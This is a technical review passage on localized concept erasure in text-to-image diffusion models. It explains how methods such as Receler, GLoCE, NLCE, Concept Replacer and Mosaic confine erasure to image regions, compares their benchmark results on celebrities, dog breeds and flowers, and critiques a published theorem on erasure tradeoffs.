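A prompt can name both an erased concept and one that should survive, such as "a portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried" after a developer has erased Musk. A gate that reads the prompt should open because Musk is named, but the erasure should then change only his part of the picture. Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested prompts of this kind, keeping only those for which the original model drew both people recognizably. A face detector recognized the other person in 56.67% of the pictures after UCE had erased Musk, and in 70.67% after MACE had.

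### From an attention map to a mask

A cross-attention layer gives each token a weight at every position in the latent. The weights for one token form an attention map of the image. For "Musk", the weights should be high where his face is forming and low elsewhere. Setting the weights above a threshold to one and the rest to zero turns the map into a mask.

The table shows invented weights for "Musk" at five places in the double portrait, and the masks that three thresholds would give.

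| | Background | Musk's face | Musk's shoulder | Space between them | Seyfried's face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Musk" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mask at 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask at 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask at 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest threshold puts Seyfried's face inside the mask. The highest threshold leaves out Musk's shoulder, which may not matter when erasing a face but would when erasing a cartoon character.

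Attention maps are also coarse. In a 16 by 16 map of a 512-pixel image, each cell is 32 pixels wide. The network has cross-attention layers at several resolutions, and *Concept Replacer* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that the high-resolution maps hold more detail but separate concepts less well than the low-resolution ones. The map for "Musk" may also miss some of his influence, because later tokens such as "Seyfried" can carry a trace of his name. MACE's first step addresses this problem.

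### Receler: a penalty outside the mask

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which badly damaged similar concepts in EraseBench, uses such a mask during training. It freezes the model and places a small module, an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The eraser after layer $l$ adds its output $o^l$ to that layer's output. Together, the erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the denoising network, and ESD's loss trains them to remove the target.

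For the mask, the original model reads a partly denoised picture together with the target's name. Averaging its attention maps $A^s$ over a set $S$ of layers, all at a quarter of the latent's width and height, gives

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} A^s_{ij} \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then penalizes whatever the erasers add outside the mask:

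$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert o^l \odot (1 - \tilde M) \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\tilde M$ is the mask enlarged to fit each one. If an eraser adds a vector of length 2 at Musk's face and one of length 0.5 at the wall behind him, only the wall counts, and it adds 0.25 to the sum. MACE also trains with a mask, but uses it to suppress attention inside the target's outline.

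Receler uses the mask only in training. When a user generates the double portrait, only this earlier training can keep the erasers from acting on Seyfried, and it used pictures generated with the target's name alone. From those pictures, the erasers learned to leave walls and clothes unchanged, but they had few chances to learn to do the same for another person's face.

Like CPE, Receler uses adversarial training. Huang and colleagues erased ten everyday classes one at a time and used an object detector to measure the effect of each part of the method. They tested erasure of the target class with paraphrased prompts, such as a description of a stealth bomber for "airplane".

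| Version | Target detected | Other classes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Whole model fine-tuned, no erasers | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Erasers and mask penalty | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers and adversarial training | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Full Receler | 17.6% | 82.1% |

With adversarial training, the mask penalty halves the damage, from 11.7 points below the unedited model to 5.8. It also improves removal, which is less expected. This may be because the erasers are penalized for changing the background, so they can lower their loss only by changing the object itself.

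The results behind these averages varied by target. Erasing "airplane" lowered the score on the other nine classes only from 88.8% to 88.4%, but erasing "dog" lowered it from 87.4% to 74.7%. Five of the nine classes tested with "dog" are animals. A penalty on the background of dog pictures gives little direct protection to a cat, which would occupy the same part of the picture as the dog. Huang and colleagues show sample images in which the car disappears and the scene behind it remains, but their scores don't cover prompts that name both a target and a retained concept.

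### GLoCE: a gate at every image position

GLoCE (Gated Low-rank adaptation for Concept Erasure), by Lee and colleagues, has a gate that uses the image features at each position to determine whether the target is present there. The gate stays active during generation, and the method needs no attention map. Lee, Lim and Chun also worked on CPE, whose gate uses the words of the prompt instead.

Let $x$ be the feature vector at one position. With the settings for celebrities, the module replaces it with

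$$f(x) = (1 - s)\,x + s\,\big[\mu_{\text{map}} + P_{\text{map}}(I - P_{\text{tar}})(x - \mu_{\text{tar}})\big]$$

where $s$ is the gate, $\mu_{\text{tar}}$ is the average feature vector in pictures of the target, and $\mu_{\text{map}}$ is the average for the concepts that replace it. $P_{\text{tar}}$ projects onto the 16 directions in which the target's features vary most, and $P_{\text{map}}$ onto the replacement's top two. When the gate is fully open, the formula removes the target's average and its 16 main directions, keeps what is left along the replacement's two directions, and adds the replacement's average. Very little of the original content survives at that position, so preservation depends almost entirely on where the gate opens.

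The gate is

$$s(x) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\alpha\,(\lVert V^\top(x - \beta)\rVert^2 - \gamma)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the average feature vector for "a celebrity", and $V$ is the main direction in which Musk differs from that average. The threshold $\gamma$ comes from pictures of three celebrities whose names have embeddings similar to Musk's. GLoCE records the highest value at any position in these pictures, then sets $\gamma$ to the mean of the recorded values plus a tolerance times their variance. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharply the gate opens.

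Suppose the three similar celebrities score 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 0.67, so with the published tolerance of 2.5 the threshold is 5.67. If Musk's face scores 9 and Seyfried's scores 2, the gate opens on his face and stays closed on hers. But it would also open on a look-alike outside those three who scores 6. Because of the squaring, if $V$ has a single direction, a face that differs from the average celebrity in exactly the opposite way to Musk's gets the same score as his.

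GLoCE computes all of this from three generated images per concept, in about two minutes for each celebrity. The choice of replacement affects how well GLoCE removes a concept. With "a person" as the replacement, 9.67% of the erased celebrities remained recognizable, compared with 1.17% when Lee and colleagues used the three celebrities who least resembled the target. They averaged over three celebrities because a single replacement could itself appear in the picture.

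The next table gives results for prompts that name two celebrities. Each cell shows the percentage of pictures in which the detector recognized the erased person, then the percentage in which it recognized the other celebrity.

| Method | Musk erased | 50 celebrities erased |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 26.67 / 57.33 | 17.17 / 13.17 |
| UCE | 2.00 / 56.67 | 0 / 20.67 |
| MACE | 0 / 70.67 | 9.50 / 81.83 |
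| GLoCE | 0.67 / 95.33 | 1.17 / 95.17 |

An ablation on the 50 celebrities shows how much of this comes from the gate.

| Version of GLoCE | Erased person recognized | Other person recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.17% | 95.17% |
| No gate | 0.67% | 74.83% |
| Gate opens more easily (tolerance 0.5) | 1.67% | 80.17% |
| Gate opens less easily (tolerance 5) | 6.50% | 97.83% |
| Threshold set from dissimilar celebrities | 1.00% | 90.50% |
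| Gate reads 16 directions instead of one | 14.83% | 98.83% |

Removing the gate lowers preservation by 20 points and improves removal by half a point. By contrast, the gate in the last row often stays closed on the target, because the extra directions also respond to the similar celebrities, which raises the threshold.

When each prompt named only one person, GLoCE kept 88.38% of the other celebrities recognizable, and CPE kept 88.26%. GLoCE's advantage should therefore lie in images that combine erased and preserved concepts, but Lee and colleagues did not test CPE on those, so it is unknown how much a gate on image positions adds to a good gate on words.

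GLoCE did less well on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator. With Barack Obama erased, the detector still recognized him in 9.64% of pictures and recognized the other person in 75.90%. GLoCE's lead was also smaller for objects. With "dog" erased, the other object in the prompt survived in 92.37% of pictures under GLoCE, 90.68% under ESD and 83.90% under MACE. A dog and the object beside it usually have less in common than two faces, so an edit without a mask does less harm to the other object.

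### NLCE: weaken, locate, then delete

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that erasing one dog breed can make the model worse at generating other breeds, even when the erasure is limited to the right region. Their tests on dogs and flowers, though, suggest that GLoCE's larger problem was failing to remove the target. Their method, NLCE, requires no training and works in three stages while the model runs.

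**The first stage** changes the text embeddings. A singular value decomposition of the target's token embeddings gives its main directions, and a second one does the same for a list of neighbors. Each direction gets a weight that depends on its share $r_i$ of the total squared singular values:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{a\,r_i}{(a - 1)\,r_i + 1}$$

With $a = 1$, the weight is simply the share. With $a = 5$, a direction with 80% of the total gets 0.95 and one with 20% gets 0.56, so the weaker direction is also largely suppressed. These weights define a matrix for the target, $P_F$, and one for the neighbors, $P_N$. Before the keys and values are formed, NLCE multiplies every embedding by

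$$P = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F$$

The middle term removes what lies along the target. The last takes the removed part and puts back whatever it shares with the neighbors.

In the two-dimensional example used for UCE, the target is $(1, 0)$ and the neighbor is $(0.8, 0.6)$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the neighbor moves by 0.80. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 reduces this to 0.48, and an unlisted concept at $(0, 1)$ doesn't move. With this setting, the target becomes $(0.64, 0.48)$, which points in the same direction as the neighbor. Similarly, after NLCE erased the alpine sea holly, a classifier labeled the resulting images as neighboring concepts such as the Mexican aster.

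NLCE finds the neighbors by searching Wikipedia titles for names whose embeddings are similar to the target's, dropping abstract or obscure ones, and ranking the rest by how much the model's pictures of them resemble the target. For Musk, the list includes Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Tim Cook. For the dog breed "Chow", the search failed, returning Shou Zi Chew and the restaurant chain Chi-Chi's, and the model could still generate the dog after the erasure. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" produced a list of dogs.

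This stage changes every token's embedding, so it can affect every part of the picture. Shi and colleagues considered editing only the target's tokens but found that the concept could return through the others.

**The second stage** builds the mask. At each denoising step, the network first runs to record its attention maps. NLCE marks a token as live if it still has a large component along the target's directions, and sums the live tokens' attention at each position to get a gate $G$. The network then runs again, with the live tokens' attention multiplied by $1 - G$. If "Elon" and "Musk" together receive 0.7 of the attention at Musk's face, the second run reduces that to 0.21. If they receive 0.1 at Seyfried's face, the second run reduces it only to 0.09.

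**The third stage** enlarges $G$ to the size of selected layers and sets their image features to zero wherever $G$ exceeds a threshold. In the double portrait, this would remove the features at Musk's face in those layers, and the network would have to fill in that region.

Shi and colleagues write that this deletion guarantees no trace of the target remains, but the deletion happens only where the gate detects the target. The Ring-A-Bell attack still succeeded in 29.6% of cases, compared with 33.1% against UCE.

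### What each stage of NLCE contributed

The ablation adds the stages one by one. On flowers, the first stage alone matched the prompts best, and adding the other two removed more of the target but slightly lowered the CLIP score. On dogs, nearly all the erasure came from the first two stages, and the third rarely activated. For nudity, the first stage was enough for some body parts but not others.

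For celebrities, Shi and colleagues measured the change outside the target's region. They located the target's face in the original picture, outlined it with a segmentation model, and computed LPIPS on everything else. The first stage alone changed the rest of the picture least, but left the erased person partly recognizable. The later stages strengthened removal and disturbed the rest slightly more. So the mask in NLCE limits the damage from a second, harsher erasure, rather than providing the initial protection for Seyfried. The second erasure is needed because the first is gentle.

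By this measure, the full method changed the surroundings less than GLoCE did for two of three targets, and less than Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers the noise prediction away from a concept during generation. The outline covers only the face, so a new jacket on the erased person counts as damage.

The table gives recognition rates on prompts with two celebrities, in the same format as before.

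| Method | Anna Kendrick erased | Elon Musk erased | Bill Clinton erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVD | 0 / 72.67 | 0 / 84.00 | 0 / 82.00 |
| SLD | 0 / 93.33 | 3.33 / 92.00 | 2.67 / 94.67 |
| GLoCE | 1.33 / 94.67 | 0.67 / 95.33 | 0 / 95.33 |
| NLCE | 0 / 94.00 | 0 / 93.33 | 1.33 / 96.67 |

Each figure comes from 150 pictures, so the two-point difference between GLoCE and NLCE for Musk is three pictures. AdaVD edits only tokens that resemble the target, yet it failed to preserve the other person in 16% to 27% of pictures, so leaving Seyfried's tokens unedited is evidently not enough to keep her face.

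There is less evidence that restoring neighbors helps. Shi and colleagues never switch that part off in their experiments on dogs, flowers or celebrities. When they varied its weight $\gamma$ for celebrities, the other person was preserved in 89.55% of pictures at 0.8, about 94.5% at 0.9 and 1.0, and 85.56% at 1.2. For dogs and flowers, they report identical retained accuracy at all three weights tested, even though the removal results change. The identical values look like a copying error.

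This approach doesn't suit artistic styles, because a style fills the whole picture and leaves nothing outside the mask to protect. Shi and colleagues left styles out of the ablation for this reason. In their style test, GPT-5 recognized Van Gogh's style in 95% of pictures before any edit, 96% after GLoCE and 55% after NLCE. However, Lee and colleagues had shown sample images in which GLoCE removed painters' styles.

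### Other ways to find the region

Concept Replacer finds the target with a separate copy of the denoising network. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the copy's key and value matrices on one to ten pictures with the concept outlined. The copy's attention maps give the mask $M$. On a set of labeled faces, the copy's outlines of features such as eyes and hair overlapped with the correct ones by 78.1% on average after training on ten examples and 70.2% after training on one.

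Inside the mask, the picture follows a replacement prompt, and outside it follows the user's prompt:

$$Z = M \odot \text{Attn}(Q, K_R, V_R) + (1 - M) \odot \text{Attn}(Q, K_P, V_P)$$

where $\text{Attn}$ is the usual cross-attention formula, $R$ marks the replacement prompt and $P$ the user's. For the double portrait, the replacement could be "a man". The localizer runs for only two or three steps early in generation. If it finds nothing, the original model continues as usual and produces exactly the picture it would have drawn anyway.

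Mosaic reads the mask off the erasure itself. Ko, Kim and Lee (2026), in *MOSAIC*, train a separate LoRA for each target on FLUX, which predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move the latent) instead of noise. At each step, they compare the original model's velocity with that of each erased model:

$$D^{(i)} = \lVert v_{\text{base}} - v^{(i)} \rVert$$

The difference turned out to be concentrated where target $i$ appears, especially in the early and middle steps. Mosaic rescales $D^{(i)}$ to run from zero to one, multiplies it by target $i$'s share of the total difference at each position, and applies a threshold. It uses the erased model's velocity inside the resulting mask and the original's at positions that no mask covers. (The printed formula for those remaining positions doesn't match this description when there are two or more targets.)

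Ko and colleagues designed Mosaic for pictures that contain several targets. With two characters to erase in each picture, it succeeded in 55.2% of cases, compared with 29.2% for a version of MACE adapted to FLUX and 4.0% for EraseAnything, which was made for FLUX. Mosaic scored 0.925 for keeping the other things in the prompt, above MACE's 0.812 and just below the 0.934 of EraseAnything, which erased almost nothing.

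Finding the region while the model runs takes extra computation. NLCE runs the denoising network twice per step and takes 5.0 seconds per image on an A100, compared with 4.1 for GLoCE and 2.2 for ESD, which adds no computation at run time. Preparing ten targets took 480 seconds for NLCE and 540 for ESD, so ESD takes less total time after about 21 images. During the first 21 steps, Mosaic needs a prediction from the original model and one from each erased model, or three per step for two targets. Concept Replacer's localizer adds little time but requires a second copy of the network in memory.

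### When only a neighbor is in the picture

A mask protects Seyfried when she appears beside Musk, but not Jeff Bezos in a portrait of his own. The mask for that portrait should be empty. If Bezos's face triggers it anyway, the mask covers his face and the method erases him as thoroughly as it would erase Musk, leaving only his suit and the wall behind him unchanged.

Whether this happens depends on how well the method distinguishes Bezos from Musk, and gates on prompts have the same problem. In GLoCE's ablation, setting the threshold from dissimilar celebrities instead of similar ones lowered preservation by almost five points, although the mask worked in the same way.

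Results from Concept Replacer hint that masks can be applied where the erased concept is absent. COCO captions contain no nudity, so a localizer for nudity should find nothing and leave every image unchanged. Yet the CLIP score on these captions fell from 31.32 to 30.67, and FID rose from 14.50 to 15.15. Differences in setup between the runs could also explain these changes, but false detections are the simpler explanation.

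Mosaic's mask makes the problem worse because it is relative. Rescaling always sets the largest difference in a picture to one, however small it was, so with one target, some position always passes the threshold, even in a picture without the target. If a LoRA trained to erase Mario also distorts Luigi, the two models differ most at Luigi, so the mask includes him and keeps the distortion. Mosaic is therefore about as safe for neighboring concepts as the adapters it combines.

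### When attention scatters

Masks made from attention maps also assume that attention to the target is concentrated in one area. Saha and colleagues found in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that when an edited model fails to erase its target, attention to the target tends to scatter across the image. The map is therefore least reliable when a second round of erasure would be most useful.

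For example, suppose Musk's face fills 30 of the 256 cells in a 16 by 16 attention map, each with a weight of 0.6. A threshold of 0.3 selects exactly those cells. If the same total attention is spread evenly over 200 cells, each has a weight of 0.09, so the mask is empty even though Musk may still be visible. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would include him in the mask again, but also most of the picture, including Seyfried.

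The risk depends on which model produces the attention map. Receler takes its maps from the original model, and GLoCE's gate doesn't use attention. NLCE is at greater risk because it records attention after its first stage has weakened the target. Shi and colleagues show that the masks settle on the target's region as the image forms, but only in a few examples. They interpret the third stage's inactivity on dogs as a sign that the earlier stages had removed most of what was left. But scattered attention would also keep that stage inactive, and some of the erased breeds were still recognizable.

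## Methods compared on the closest neighbors

Most of the results so far come from teams testing their own method on targets they chose. Two studies from 2026 each ran ten or more methods under one protocol and checked concepts that closely resemble the target. *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, by Wang and colleagues, is broader and doesn't propose an erasure method of its own. The other is Shi and colleagues' evaluation of NLCE on dog breeds and flowers.

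### Thirteen methods on five targets

Wang and colleagues erased "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. For each target, they generated 100 images from prompts that name it, 100 to 235 from prompts that only imply it, and 50 for each neighbor and for each of three unrelated concepts, such as a cactus or a police car. They then used CLIP to assign every image one of 65 labels.

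Six of the methods have not been described yet. SalUn fine-tunes the weights with the largest gradients for the target, and EraseDiff balances erasing the target against retaining other content. STEREO searches for embeddings that bring the target back, then suppresses the whole space they span. SEOT and SAFREE alter the prompt's embeddings while the model runs, and SAeUron switches off internal features tied to the target.

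In the table, removal is the percentage of images from direct prompts that CLIP did not label as the target. The other columns show recognition rates for neighbors and unrelated concepts as percentages of the unedited model's rates.

| Method | Removal | Neighbors | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
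| EraseDiff | 79.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
| SAeUron (no castle) | 78.4 | 59.0 | 89.2 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

No method averaged both above 90 on removal and above 80 on neighbors. Of the four methods that removed more than 99%, CPE kept the most neighbors. Its gate left unrelated concepts almost unchanged but still lost more than a quarter of the neighbors. TRUST scored about five points lower than CPE on removal and about five points higher on neighbors.

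UCE ranked at the top, but Wang and colleagues ran it without a retain list, so its preservation term had no effect. A list that named the pony or the lynx might have changed both scores. UCE's results also varied widely across the five targets, with standard deviations of 18 points on removal and 25 on neighbors.

### Neighbors that are kinds of the target

The neighbors of "dog" in this study are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. These are all dogs in the ordinary sense of the word, so a model that can no longer draw dogs shouldn't draw them either. STEREO's neighbor score of 1.8 for "dog" could therefore count as thorough removal, and ESD's 93.5 as a failure, since a user could still get a dog by naming a breed.

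The label list can also make removal look more complete than it is. It contains "beagle" and "labrador" as well as "dog", so if an edited model generates a clear picture of a beagle for the prompt "a dog", CLIP may label it "beagle", which counts as a successful removal.

The next table shows how many of each target's neighbors are kinds of the target. Overlap is the study's measure of how much the target shares its internal activations with its neighbors.

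| Target | Neighbors that are kinds of it | Overlap | STEREO's neighbor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 of 5 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| Bear | 4 of 5 | 0.82 | 13.8 |
| Horse | 4 of 7 | 0.81 | 14.7 |
| Cat | 1 of 5 | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Castle | at most 1 of 6 | 0.27 | 32.0 |

Wang and colleagues take the last two columns as evidence that overlap causes damage. But the share of neighbors that are kinds of the target concept falls in the same order, and it would explain STEREO's scores equally well.

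Snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car help separate the two explanations because nearly all their neighbors are kinds of the target, such as cobra, salmon and oak. Overlap for these five targets ranges from 0.37 to 0.83, yet the average neighbor score over four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8. Overlap may still matter, but its effect looks much smaller when the neighbors are of a similar type.

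### Prompts that leave out the name

The indirect prompts use words that image captions often pair with the target, such as "jockey", "saddle" and "polo" when the target is a horse. The unedited model generated the target for 58.7% of these prompts. After erasure, the rate was 0.5% under SLD, 3.0% under RECE, 3.5% under STEREO, 8.4% under SAFREE and 9.0% under AdvUnlearn. The rate was 10.5% under UCE, 12.8% under SalUn, 17.4% under EraseDiff, 20.9% under ESD, 24.5% under SEOT and 27.6% under SAeUron.

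UCE's 10.5% average across five targets has a standard deviation of 23.4 points. A spread that large is possible only if one target accounts for almost all of the average, and that target must have reappeared in about half of its indirect images.

The averages also combine targets with very different starting rates. Before any edit, indirect prompts produced a cat 96% of the time but a castle only 9.5% of the time. The best per-target result was SEOT's on "castle", where it removed castles from 98% of the images made with direct prompts and kept 98% of the neighbors. With indirect prompts, castles still appeared in 6.5% of images, only about a third less often than before the edit. For "dog", indirect prompts produced a dog 30% of the time after SEOT, slightly above the unedited model's 27%.

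AdvUnlearn did best on "cat". CLIP found no cats in its images from either direct or indirect prompts, and its neighbor score was 72.4. With STEREO, CLIP found cats in 7% of images for each kind of prompt, and the neighbor score was only 27.6. At least for this target, STEREO's heavy damage to neighbors did not come with stronger removal.

### Results on SDXL and FLUX

On the newer generators, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD, with three targets.

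| Target | SDXL: removal / neighbors | FLUX: removal / neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 99 / 90.9 | 83 / 37.8 |
| Castle | 91 / 85.0 | 85 / 40.5 |
| Dog | 77 / 77.1 | 78 / 35.6 |

On SDXL, ESD scored above 90 on removal and above 80 on neighbors for both the cat and the castle, although their overlaps were 0.65 and 0.72. On v1.4, none of the methods with per-target scores did so for any target with an overlap above 0.37. High overlap evidently doesn't rule out a good result, at least on direct prompts. Wang and colleagues report no rates for indirect prompts on SDXL.

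On FLUX, unrelated concepts kept scores of 95 or more, while neighbors lost about 60%. Training settings may explain part of the difference between the generators, because Wang and colleagues trained different layers on each, used different learning rates, and trained FLUX for more steps.

### How the study measures overlap

To estimate overlap, Wang and colleagues put each concept's name into the same 50 prompt templates. Halfway through generation, they record the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network and average it over the image, which gives one vector per prompt. If the target is "horse", a "horse" vector counts as shared when its distance to at least one of a neighbor's vectors is no more than the median distance between two "horse" vectors. The overlap is the fraction of the target's vectors that are shared.

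The ranking of the five targets was fairly stable across layers and time steps, but the overlap values varied. For "castle", the overlap was 0.77 at step 10 of 50, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40.

Vectors that are close together can also still be separable. Two "horse" vectors differ mainly because their prompts describe different scenes, so the median distance between them largely measures how much scenes vary. A donkey on a beach may lie within that distance of a horse on a beach even if one direction separates every donkey from every horse. An edit could then act along that direction.

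### The theorem and its assumptions

From this overlap, Wang and colleagues derive a minimum for the damage that any method must do:

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average distance the edit moves the layer's output for prompts about other concepts. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region of activations that other concepts' regions also cover. The allowed failure rate $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt may still produce the target, and $L$ is a smoothness constant. With $\kappa = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $L = 0.174$, the minimum $\gamma$ is about 4.4 units. If the formula is right, no method can remove the target perfectly without damaging other concepts when $\kappa$ is above zero.

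The proof relies on three assumptions.

Smoothness means that if the layer's output moves by distance $d$, the probability of seeing the target changes by at most $Ld$. Wang and colleagues compared hundreds of prompt pairs and found that this bound held for all of them with $L = 0.174$. Those pairs all came from the unedited model, whereas the proof compares the unedited model with an edited one.

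An edit that removes the target must move the output for every prompt in the target's region by at least some amount $\Delta$. This mostly follows from smoothness: if the target's probability changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, lowering it from 1 to $\varepsilon$ requires a movement of at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. In tests on "horse", six methods moved the outputs for horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units on average.

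The **proportional mass** assumption requires that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. It appears only in the proof in the appendix.

Erasure moves everything in the target's region by at least $\Delta$, including the part it shares with other concepts. A fraction $\kappa$ of the other prompts lies in this shared part, so the average movement over all the other prompts is at least $\kappa\Delta$.

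### Why the proof doesn't hold

The first step fails because prompts for other concepts don't have to move when they lie in the shared part. Suppose the layer's output is a single number, 0 for every horse prompt and 5 for every donkey prompt, and let $L = 0.2$. The theorem widens each region by a chosen radius, here 10, so the horse region runs from −10 to 10 and the donkey region from −5 to 15. The overlap covers 15 of the horse region's 20 units, so $\kappa = 0.75$. Removing every horse requires a movement of at least $1/0.2 = 5$, so the theorem implies that donkey prompts move by at least 3.75 on average.

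An edit could move horse prompts from 0 to 5 and leave donkey prompts where they are. A request for a horse would then produce a donkey, and a request for a donkey would produce the same picture as before. Removal would be perfect, with no damage. All three assumptions would hold, including the third, since every donkey prompt lies in the overlap.

The error is in how the proof widens the region. Erasure has to move the horse prompts themselves, and the proof extends this to everything within the radius "by continuity". But a continuous movement can be 5 at one point and 0 at another point five units away. The proof would also need a limit $K$ on how quickly the movement changes with position. A prompt at distance $r$ from a horse prompt would then have to move by at least

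$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} - Kr$$

With $K = 0.2$, the donkey prompts would have to move by at least $5 - 1 = 4$. A limit like this may well apply to a plain weight edit, which responds gradually as its input changes. It would constrain a gate much less, because a gate can open sharply between two similar inputs.

An edit can also use information that the probed layer doesn't show. Two prompts with nearly the same averaged output at that layer still have different words, and may differ in other layers or in parts of the image. CPE's gate uses the words, and GLoCE's uses each position in the image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one layer doesn't determine the picture, and they let $L$ account for everything else. That can make $L$ so large that the minimum means little. They report that SEOT had no measurable effect on a later layer they probed, although it removed the target from 82.6%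 of direct images. If a target can be removed with almost no movement in that layer, a minimum stated in terms of that movement is close to zero.

The second step has a separate problem. It treats $\kappa$, which is a share of the target's region, as a share of other concepts' prompts. The theorem averages equally over all other concepts, and in the study's list of 65, only five of the 64 others are neighbors of "dog". Wang and colleagues say the rest overlap with it negligibly. Even if every prompt for the five neighbors fell in the overlap, they would make up only $5/64$, or 8%, of the prompts. The proof requires 89%, which would have to include many prompts for unrelated concepts such as teapots and volcanoes. Using the true share would lower the minimum more than tenfold.

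Wang and colleagues offer one numerical check. For each target, they calculated the value of $L$ that would make STEREO's damage equal the minimum, and found it nearly constant, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. But they took the overlap from the middle layer and the movement from the later one. With the later layer's overlaps, which the appendix also lists (such as 0.39 for "castle" and 0.36 for "cat"), $L$ is no longer nearly constant and ranges from 0.0015 to 0.0050.

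The measurements don't depend on the proof. All thirteen methods damaged neighbors more than unrelated concepts, and none combined strong removal with strong preservation on average. These results show a tradeoff in the methods tested, but they don't show that every method must face it.

### Dog breeds and flowers

Shi and colleagues avoid the problem of subtypes by erasing a single breed or flower, so it is clear that every other breed or flower should survive. They used 94 dog breeds and 34 flowers, with 25 images of each, and classifiers trained to recognize individual breeds and flowers. Each cell gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognized the target, then the percentage for the other breeds or flowers.

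| Method | Chesapeake Bay retriever erased | Bluetick (a hound) erased | Camellia erased | Ten breeds erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4 / 49.12 | 0 / 56.65 | 32 / 58.18 | 3.6 / 10.24 |
| RECE | 0 / 61.46 | 0 / 73.33 | 0 / 70.18 | 2.0 / 19.52 |
| MACE | 0 / 42.58 | 0 / 45.63 | 4 / 54.18 | 0.4 / 1.52 |
| SPM | 8 / 60.43 | 12 / 60.77 | 28 / 69.09 | 43.2 / 58.05 |
| AdaVD | 0 / 60.65 | 0 / 60.77 | 60 / 69.94 | 34.4 / 60.00 |
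| GLoCE | 84 / 74.49 | 28 / 73.59 | 92 / 78.55 | 78.0 / 78.33 |
| NLCE | 16 / 79.13 | 0 / 75.91 | 12 / 84.24 | 26.8 / 91.90 |

NLCE preserved the most in every column, though the team that developed it ran the test. It removed targets less reliably. The test used only 25 images of a single target, the retriever, so NLCE's 16% is four images and SPM's 8% is two. When Shi and colleagues erased ten breeds, they said one failure, the Chow, inflated NLCE's average. But even if every Chow image survived, the other nine breeds would still average about 19%.

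After ten erasures, MACE could barely draw recognizable dogs of any breed. It had kept about 80% of other celebrities recognizable after erasing 100 celebrities, but its preservation terms included the people it kept. For the breeds, Shi and colleagues ran every rival method at its standard settings.

The paper's description of RECE as causing "severe neighbor forgetting" fits the result when ten breeds were erased, but not when only the bluetick was erased. In that case, RECE removed the bluetick completely and kept nearly as many other breeds as NLCE did.

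### Why AdaVD scores so low

AdaVD's 60.65% looks hard to reconcile with its earlier results. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* also lists an FID of only 5.72 for Mickey and 2.32 for dogs when AdaVD erased Snoopy. Breeds are a harder test than cartoon characters. AdaVD represents a target by the last token of its name, so the word "retriever" in "golden retriever" should open the gate. But few of the 94 breeds share that word, and AdaVD's score was almost the same when the target was the bluetick.

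AdaVD's preservation scores barely change with what it erases. They are 60.65% and 60.77% when each of the two breeds is erased alone, and 60.00% when ten breeds are erased together. For flowers, they are 70.67% with the alpine sea holly erased, 69.94% with the camellia and 69.33% with ten flowers. SPM's scores are just as steady. Damage from erasure should grow with the number of targets, as it does under UCE and MACE.

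A difference in setup would explain this better. The table in Shi and colleagues' paper lists the unedited model at 100% for every target and retained set, which is higher than expected from a breed classifier that is 97.3% accurate. The scores may therefore count only images that the classifier had recognized before erasure. If AdaVD's own code then starts from different noise or uses a different sampler, it generates different dogs, and the classifier will fail to recognize some of them even without erasure. A score of 60% could then mean that AdaVD did almost no damage. Running the unedited model through each method's code would settle the question, but the paper reports no such test.

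The images themselves support the same conclusion. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a metric related to FID, compares the edited model's images with the original's as a set, so changing the starting noise hardly affects it. With the retriever erased, KID was 0.07 for both SPM and NLCE, 0.10 for AdaVD and 0.96 for MACE. SPM and NLCE had the same KID even though their recognition scores differ by 19 points. MACE's damage to other breeds is therefore probably real, but the ranking of AdaVD, SPM and NLCE on preservation is unreliable.

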